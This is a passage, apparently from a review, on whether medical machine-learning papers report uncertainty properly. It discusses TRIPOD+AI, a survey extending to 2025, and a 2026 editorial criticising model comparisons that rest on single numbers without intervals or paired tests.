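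These reviews can't show whether TRIPOD+AI has helped, because they cover papers from 2022 and 2023, before it appeared. The survey by Zeng and colleagues extends to June 2025 and found no improvement in the choice of significance tests, but researchers often finish their analyses long before publication, so some of the later papers may also predate the guideline. Some recent papers report the interval around a difference, including the 2026 study of walking measurements in Parkinson's disease, but a few examples don't show how common the practice has become.

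In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues write that researchers still usually compare models on single numbers, often given to two or three decimal places. They call claims of superiority without intervals or paired tests "at best overstated and at worst misleading". They want leading journals to accept only studies with external validation on large independent data sets and clear reporting of uncertainty. The editorial offers no new counts, so it is evidence of what four experienced researchers see in the literature, not of a trend. Repeating the MICCAI review on papers submitted after 2024 would test more directly whether practice has changed.
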